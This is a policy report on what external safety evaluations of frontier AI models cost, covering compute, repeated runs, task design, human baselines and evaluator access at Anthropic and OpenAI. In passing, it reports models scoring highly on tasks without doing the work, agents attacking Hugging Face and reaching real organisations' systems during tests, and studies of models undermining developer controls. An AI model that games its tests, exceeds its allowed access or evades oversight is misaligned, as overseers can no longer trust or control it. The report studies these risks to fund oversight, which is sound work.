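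Agents are much more expensive to test. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One task may take hundreds of steps, and the agent usually has to reread the record of its earlier steps as it goes. Researchers can shorten agent tests by dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard, but this cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each remaining task still takes many steps.

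Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, adds to the cost. An agent's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tests to new software, two of the five models it compared scored significantly higher on the old system. Evaluators also can't rely on the most expensive setup to perform best. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to pay to try several setups, including some that perform poorly.

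The most detailed public accounts of agent testing come from one project. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of the project's benchmarks, and a total of about $46,000 for 242 full benchmark runs. The cost data for the second total came from the same leaderboard after more runs were added, so the two totals don't confirm each other, although the Hugging Face article treats the second as an independent reproduction of the first.

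Costs also vary widely around the averages. The table combines figures from the Hugging Face article with a recent one from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each row gives the cost of running one model or agent through the whole test once.

| Test | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 scenarios for language models | $85–$10,926 in access fees |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
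| GAIA | Research tasks for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 AI research papers | about $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (2026) | 68 unsolved mathematics problems | about $20,000 |

The MLE-Bench and PaperBench figures are for OpenAI's o1 models, which are now old, so a current model could cost more or less. PaperBench also shows that grading can be expensive. Another AI model grades each replication against a detailed list of criteria, which costs $66 per paper with a small model and would cost about $830 with o1. Grading all 20 papers with o1 would cost $16,600, about twice the $8,000 in access fees for the attempts themselves.

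Most of these figures use the prices that customers pay. A developer that runs the tests on its own computers pays for chips and electricity but not for its own profit margin, so its direct cost is probably lower. The difference matters less when computing capacity is scarce, because the developer could have used the same chips for research or to serve paying customers.

### How many times to run each test

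Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt gives weak evidence. If an agent's true success rate on a task is *p* and the evaluator runs *n* independent attempts, the measured rate typically differs from the true one by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. The table assumes a true rate of 50% and a cost of $300 per attempt, the spending limit that Epoch AI set for its mathematics test.

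| Attempts at one task | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 50 percentage points |
| 8 | $2,400 | 18 percentage points |
| 32 | $9,600 | 9 percentage points |
| 128 | $38,400 | 4 percentage points |

Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, so it costs four times as much. In a large project like the one by Kapoor and colleagues, running every attempt eight times instead of once would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

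Rare behaviour is even more expensive to measure. An agent that misbehaves in 30% of attempts has about a 6% chance of completing eight attempts without misbehaving. If it misbehaves in 1% of attempts, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. At $300 per attempt, that is $90,000 for one task. A legal standard that requires evaluators to rule out rare failures would therefore cost far more to meet than one that requires an average score.

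Epoch AI's results show how much the number of attempts and the budget can matter. It gave five AI models 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős to prove or disprove in a form that a computer can check. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

Epoch AI then ran GPT-6 Astra again with larger budgets and different setups. The model solved three more problems, and the total cost of all attempts rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. It solved one of these problems in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three attempts. All four successful attempts cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ruled them out. Because Epoch AI changed the budgets, setups and number of attempts together, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.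 But a safety evaluator with a small budget could clearly miss an ability that a user with more money would find.

Repeating tasks doesn't make up for having too few of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design AI experiments, with six attempts at each of eight tasks. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so a full evaluation could take up to 1,920 chip-hours, or about $4,800 at the $2.50 an hour that the Hugging Face article assumes. That doesn't include the tokens used by the model under test or by the second AI model that carried out its experiments. The best model matched the human experts' results with an estimated 2.3 times less computing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. More attempts would narrow that range a little, but narrowing it much further would require more tasks, which people have to design.

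### Newer models cost more to test

The computing needed to test the best models has become more expensive, whereas California's economists expected privacy assessments to get cheaper after the first year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They studied three benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics and software engineering, between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of one run through a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price.

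The same researchers found that the price of any fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both trends can hold at once because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. If each unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper but the best score takes a hundred times as much computing, the total cost rises tenfold. A developer could therefore retest last year's model cheaply, but a mandate that applies to each new frontier model would keep requiring tests of the most expensive models.

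The range of 3 to 18 is too wide for a budget forecast. A test that costs $1,000 today would cost $9,000 in two years at the lower rate and $324,000 at the higher one. The trend is also based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and many of the early tests were so cheap that a large percentage increase added little money. Evaluators can limit what they spend, as Epoch AI did, but a tight limit makes their results a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

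### Designing tasks and paying people to try them

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that their eight evaluation tasks took an average of 30 hours each to design and build, or 240 hours in total. At $250 an hour, roughly the assumed $500,000 salary spread over a working year, this work would cost $60,000.

Tasks also need maintenance. METR increased its main set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it updated another 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others let a model score highly without doing the work. Checking for such cheating takes labour too. In *TasteVal*, an AI auditor examined every run, and the researchers then confirmed each suspicious result by hand.

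Even a well-made task can become useless once models can complete it every time. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks, claims that benchmarks now become too easy for models within months and that test questions leak into training data. It sells replacements, so it has an interest in saying this, but METR has had a similar problem. Its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) concludes that METR must build much longer ones. An evaluator can spread the cost of designing a task over every model it tests, but the saving shrinks if the task is only useful for one or two generations of models.

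A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do, so evaluators pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks and set a "human baseline". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR used baselines from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals earned bonuses for finishing and for working faster than others, and reviewers checked recordings of their screens. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It discarded failures, attempts that broke the rules and some attempts on tasks it didn't need, so it paid for more attempts than it could use.

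The experts who provide a human baseline can cost far more than the model being evaluated. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts, at least two for each task, including for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the subject beforehand. The best model cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did. If each expert made one attempt, the human baseline cost about as much as 720 attempts by that model, enough to evaluate it 15 times. A Redwood Research blog post similarly estimates that, on other tasks that leading models complete about half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as people.

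Evaluators can reuse a human baseline, so a developer wouldn't have to pay for a new one with every model. But the longest tasks, which are the ones that still challenge frontier models, are also the most expensive to give to people. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It estimates the rest, which saves money but makes the comparison between models and people less certain. If a regulator required measured baselines, it would add a large cost that even METR, a leading evaluator, has mostly avoided.

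### Special materials

Some tests need scarce or dangerous materials, and few evaluators have published what they paid for them. One exception is the price of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which AI models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each and compete with the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

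A test with ten zero-days would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which could match the labour cost of the six assessors. The flaws may not stay useful for long, because they stop being zero-days once the software's maker learns about them. An evaluator could keep them secret to preserve the test, but that would leave the software's users exposed. Canal's range is one executive's estimate for an unusual kind of test, so it doesn't belong in every evaluation's budget. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would avoid the purchase but put other people's systems at risk.

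### What evaluators' budgets show

The evaluation sector is small. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and had fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Even after this growth, a four-month project with six assessors would occupy about a fifth of Vals AI's staff.

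The two METR figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. A commitment may be paid out over several years, while the 2024 figure covers contributions in a single year. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from one group of donors, more than all the contributions METR reported for that year.

The cost of an evaluation cannot be calculated from METR's budget alone. METR published three reports on evaluations of frontier models in 2024, and dividing its contributions by three gives about $4.5 million per report. But that money also paid for research and for tasks that METR could reuse, and the figure leaves out what developers spend. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic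 provide access and tokens, so the developer still pays for much of the computing.

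## What does giving evaluators access cost the company?

A developer that gives evaluators access has to do the work of arranging it and risks leaking confidential information. The best evidence comes from voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026. They show what access involves, but neither company has said how much it costs, and a legal mandate could require more or less access than these agreements provide.

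### What access consists of

The simplest form of access is an account on a product anyone can use. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. The developer might waive usage fees but has little else to do. But the evaluator learns little about how the company built or tested the model.

Testing a model before release takes more preparation. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through its development. For GPT-5, outside groups tested how well the model could hack and plan laboratory work, and whether it would deceive people or evade oversight. For such tests, a company has to create restricted accounts, agree on confidentiality terms and keep the right version of the model running until the tests finish. Evaluators may also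 want the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This can reveal an intention to deceive, but a rival could use it to train its own model.

The next level of access is to internal documents and staff. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Existing documents probably take the least work to provide, since someone only has to check that they are safe to share. Written answers have to be prepared for the evaluator, and interviews take up the time of the people who know the models best.

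The company also has to review what the evaluator writes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so participating companies would have to repeat this review each time.

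How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, discusses several kinds of assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An evaluator who repeats the developer's tests may need a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum warns that this takes substantial time and computing, and that it may be impossible if the tests rely on secret techniques or on systems the company can't share securely. An evaluator who brings their own tests needs the model but fewer of these records. One who only reviews the company's reasoning needs many documents but hardly any computing. The Forum speaks for the companies that would bear these costs, but it describes practices its members already use or have considered.

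### More confidence requires more access

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should get more access when an audit is meant to provide more confidence, which is graded on four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general. Auditors at that level mostly draw conclusions about a particular system, so a developer could give them much of what they need with an account and a well-prepared set of documents.

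The second audit level, which covers the whole company, is recommended as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. Depending on its scope, an audit at this level could require access to the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff.

If auditors accept the company's selection of documents, employees can check each one before handing it over. If auditors have to establish that nothing important is missing, they need to look in places the company didn't point them to, so the company has to control access to whole systems instead of checking individual documents. Controlling access would matter even more at the fourth level, where auditors could rule out material deception, but nobody can estimate what that level would cost until someone develops the methods.

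If a law doesn't specify how much access evaluators must get, the cost to the company is left open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining it. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply with the Code while one spends far more than the other. The paper also finds that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable.

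### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing. Instead of publishing this information, Anthropic lets evaluators examine it and publish their conclusions.

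Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

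Desks and laptops for six people cost very little. Giving them broad access while withholding some material is probably harder, because a company's internal systems may not separate that material neatly from the rest. Anthropic would have to find customer data, legal advice and architectural details wherever employees had stored them, or restrict METR's access so tightly that it no longer resembled an employee's.

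METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as the categories for redaction, while CNA describes the same three as off limits to METR. If CNA is right, METR should rarely have anything in those categories to redact.

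Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. The lowest tier exposes the fewest secrets, but Anthropic has to approve each report. At the top tier, Anthropic has less control over publication and much more to lose if an evaluator makes a mistake.

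Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that the team would use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks, but Krell noted that those banks get teams of examiners and follow procedures developed over decades. If a mandate required larger teams, the company would have more people to vet, equip and trust with its secrets.

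### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. The main difference from METR's arrangement at Anthropic is that OpenAI negotiated a separate scope for each assessor.

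Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. At the salary assumed in the previous section, the team's labour would cost about $1.0 million.

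Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

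Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has the most detailed public terms for evaluator access. It will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace, while Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

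METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, test relevant checkpoints and examine the company's monitoring records. Goodfire, which analyses how AI models work internally, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

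| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models undermining controls | Internal tests of model alignment |
| Access | Close to that of risk assessment staff | Selected code, data, training results and checkpoints | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions and the attestation rule | Redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

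Under the attestation rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo would have to find logs that prove it or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

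The rule protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake or careless remark being reported as fact. But it requires somebody to investigate and approve each statement, and it lets OpenAI keep an accurate but unwelcome account out of the report if Apollo can't find other evidence.

Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to redact evidence. Transluce can also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models, but it can include them in the unredacted report it gives the Safety and Security Committee.

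### Less access than OpenAI promised

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee.

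Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's account of the terms largely matches the assessors' own. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

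OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and he considers the assessors credible.

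These restrictions make the OpenAI pilots a poor guide to the cost of employee-like access. The restrictions reduce the number of secrets at risk but create work for OpenAI, which has to approve interviewees, consider requests for more access and decide which statements to attest. A mandate for broader access could require less of this work but expose OpenAI to a larger loss if something leaked.

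### What a leak could cost

A leak could reveal training methods or unreleased models to competitors, expose weaknesses in a company's safeguards to attackers, or create legal problems. In 2025, Surge AI, a data-labelling contractor for Anthropic, left a spreadsheet in a publicly accessible online folder. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when helping to train Claude and over 50 that they had to avoid, including The New York Times and Reddit. The article suggests that copyright concerns explained the exclusions and that the leak could add to Anthropic's legal risk. Anthropic said it had not known about the list. Surge AI was not an evaluator, but the case shows that a company can lose control of information through an outside firm's mistake.

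The expected cost of such a leak depends on two numbers:

Expected cost = increase in the chance of a leak × loss if it happens

Suppose a leaked training method would cost a developer $1 billion in lost advantage. If embedding evaluators raised the chance of that leak by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $1 million, about as much as the labour of six assessors for four months. An increase of one percentage point would raise the expected cost to $10 million. The size of the loss and the added risk are both hypothetical, and outsiders have no good way to estimate them.

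The risk of a leak counts as a cost of evaluation only to the extent that evaluation increases it. A developer already trusts its employees with its secrets, and they can leave for a competitor. Six carefully vetted outsiders might add little to that risk, although they may also work with the company's rivals.

Some trade secrets are also evidence of risk, so companies can't solve the problem by withholding all of them. The rewards OpenAI uses in training are part of its method for building models, but Apollo needs to see them to judge whether training encourages models to undermine controls. A detailed description of a monitoring system would help an evaluator find its gaps and help an attacker exploit them. Even a company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research can matter to both competitors and safety assessors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes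 that the relevant section of Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey.

### Negotiating over publication

A Reuters story, republished by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, described how companies and evaluators had argued over this problem. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals.

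Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

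One precaution under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, which would take staff away from other tasks and might make interviewees less candid. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so its six people at Anthropic would be more than 12% of them, and it would need a different team for OpenAI. Applied across the industry, this precaution could make evaluators scarcer and more expensive.

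Evaluators accept that companies have secrets to protect but want to limit how much secrecy can shape their findings. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe the limits of its work (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

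Evaluators also offer safeguards. METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026, and Transluce has accepted staff screening, company devices and advance review of its report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it so that no auditor sees the original.

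Another safeguard is to let the evaluator judge the redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). This gave readers an independent opinion on whether the company had removed too much. But in its review of the section on automated research, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

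Embarrassment is a separate cost from a leak, though companies may be tempted to treat them alike. In a May 2026 review of that section, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were not detailed enough. Publishing that criticism might have hurt Anthropic's reputation, but independent reviews are meant to report such problems. A redaction rule like the one in Apollo's agreement, which covers secrets but not unfavourable findings, is meant to separate leaks from embarrassment.

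Evaluators may still hold back even if the company has no formal veto. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers edited its structure and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A legal duty to admit evaluators should weaken that pressure, though some pressure may remain if the company can choose a different evaluator next time.

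### When a test goes wrong

Evaluations can also harm people outside the company. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models being tested had reached real organisations' systems, in some cases during tests run by an outside partner. A test of hacking ability needs a realistic target, so its designers have to isolate the model from real systems. If the isolation fails, the developer may have to pay for an investigation, repairs, better security and any legal claims.

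The consequences can last for months. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days over three visits after finding gaps in the data. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and not all 80 incidents should be counted as failed evaluations.

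Incidents can also halt other tests. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had stopped external cyber evaluations. While tests are suspended, a developer may have to keep paying staff and keep computing reserved for them. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can postpone the evaluation or release the model without it. A mandate would need a rule for required tests that become unsafe to run. Without one, a developer could be unable to comply even if its evaluator had done nothing wrong.

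Mandatory external evaluation causes only some of these costs. Developers already test their models for hacking ability, so an accident in a test the company would have run anyway is not a cost of the mandate. A mandate adds risk when it leads to extra tests or has an outside partner run tests on less secure systems. Contracts would then have to specify who isolates the model, who can stop the test and who pays for any damage.

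Deeper access could also prevent some incidents. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more embedded work. The timing supports its point about final tests but doesn't prove that embedded evaluators would have noticed the problem. If they had, the money saved by avoiding the attack and the investigation that followed could have covered a good deal of access.

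## How much staff time does evaluation take, and whose?

No developer appears to have published how many hours its employees spend on an external evaluation. The evidence comes from job advertisements, press interviews and evaluators' accounts of voluntary reviews. It suggests that the total is modest, but that many of the hours come from a few researchers the company can't easily replace.

### One review, step by step

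The most useful record is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it gives dates for each step. METR reviewed one section of one report, checking Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with supporting evidence, which the team could discuss with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. Anthropic also had to check the text for confidential information. METR published the review on 8 May, nine weeks after the work began.

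Anthropic's staff probably worked on the review for only a small part of those nine weeks. In an earlier review, they answered more than two dozen questions from METR. If each answer took three hours to draft and check, 24 answers would take 72 hours, or nearly two weeks of one researcher's time.

METR's findings created some of the work. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, five of whom it had asked to clarify their answers. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the most important question, so it expected Anthropic to correct its report. The larger, more detailed survey that METR wanted would also take more staff time.

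Testing a model requires different help. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. It also asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company's teams most experienced in evaluating that model. An engineer can set up the access, but only those teams can explain how to get the model to perform at its best.

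The table divides the work into stages. METR and AISI rarely give job titles, so the last column is partly an inference.

| Stage | Work inside the company | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agreeing on questions, contracts and confidentiality | Lawyers and operations staff, with a researcher who knows what evidence exists |
| Model access | Preparing accounts, model versions and safeguard controls | Infrastructure engineers |
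| Technical support | Explaining the model and sharing internal test results | Researchers who have tested that model |
| Answering questions | Writing replies and giving interviews | Researchers who ran the tests or wrote the risk report |
| Checking facts | Reading drafts and correcting errors | Mostly the same researchers |
| Fixing faults | Repairing safeguards and correcting reports | Safety engineers and the report's writers |
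| Signing off | Approving redactions and publication | Lawyers, security staff and executives |

A company can add lawyers and operations staff fairly quickly for the first and last stages. The middle stages are harder to staff because a new researcher doesn't know why a colleague chose a particular test six months ago. Good records reduce the dependence on those colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving reviewers documents that explain the company's methods, assumptions and decision thresholds, but also says that reviews work best with repeated exchanges between reviewers and developers.

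Too little time for those exchanges can weaken the result. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's staff wrote that they could have settled some disagreements with reviewers through "more discussion and more time". They published anyway because they considered the subject urgent. They had two sets of criticisms to answer, one from METR and one from Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

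The staff time a company needs depends as much on how often it is reviewed as on how long each review lasts. METR's *Updates*, its list of publications, shows four assessments of Anthropic or OpenAI between 22 September and 5 November 2026. Three concerned Anthropic. One tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and two reviewed sections of the company's August risk report. A Massachusetts bill would require a comparable pace by law, with an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). If each of these roughly four assessments a year lasted nine weeks, a developer would have one under way for about 36 weeks of the year.

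AISI's tiered system would reduce the demand on staff. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Only worrying or surprising results lead to the next tier, which adds manual work. The most intensive tests can take several weeks, so a law that required them for every model would use far more of the researchers' time.

### What an hour of a researcher's time is worth

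IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a 2026 vacancy for a safety researcher paying $295,000 to $445,000 a year. At the midpoint of $370,000, an hour of the researcher's time costs about $178, so the 72 hours of answers would cost about $12,800 before overheads.

That figure is accurate only if the company can hire someone else to do the researcher's normal work. If it can't, the cost is the value of the work left undone, which economists call the opportunity cost. Suppose the researcher would have spent those two weeks fixing a weakness in a system that monitors AI agents. Answering the evaluator's questions then leaves the weakness in place for two more weeks, and avoiding that delay could be worth far more or less than $12,800.

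The burden on staff also depends on the size of the team. If an evaluation takes half the time of two researchers for nine weeks, it uses nine person-weeks, or about $64,000 in pay. That is an eighth of the team's capacity over the period if it has eight people who know the model well, and a fortieth if it has 40.

Staff time is harder to spare just before a release, when the same researchers are running the company's own tests, than in a quiet month. AISI tries to reduce the rush by designing its experiments, reviewing them and drafting the form of its report before it receives the model. A developer could also prepare early, for instance by keeping test records that outsiders can follow.

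Part of the loss from displaced work may fall on people outside the company. If a researcher puts off work on a safety technique that other developers would have used, those developers lose too, and the company has no reason to count their loss. But an evaluation can also be a better use of staff time than the work it displaces. For example, METR found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring during its three-week exercise there. The engineers who helped probably had few better ways to find them, though fixing them required more work.

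### More paperwork or more safety staff?

Critics of mandates worry that safety researchers will end up writing documents, and they already write many pages. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report, Anthropic's second, runs to 186 pages and covers only February to July. Its length shows how much material an auditor might have to check and how much the company's staff might have to explain, but not how much work an American audit requirement would add, because none was in force when Anthropic wrote it.

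Documentation and safety research also overlap. The August report discloses an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Finding the gap and working out its consequences was safety work, even though the result was a few pages in a report. Answering the same question for three evaluators in three formats would be closer to paperwork, and regulators could spare developers much of it by accepting a common set of documents.

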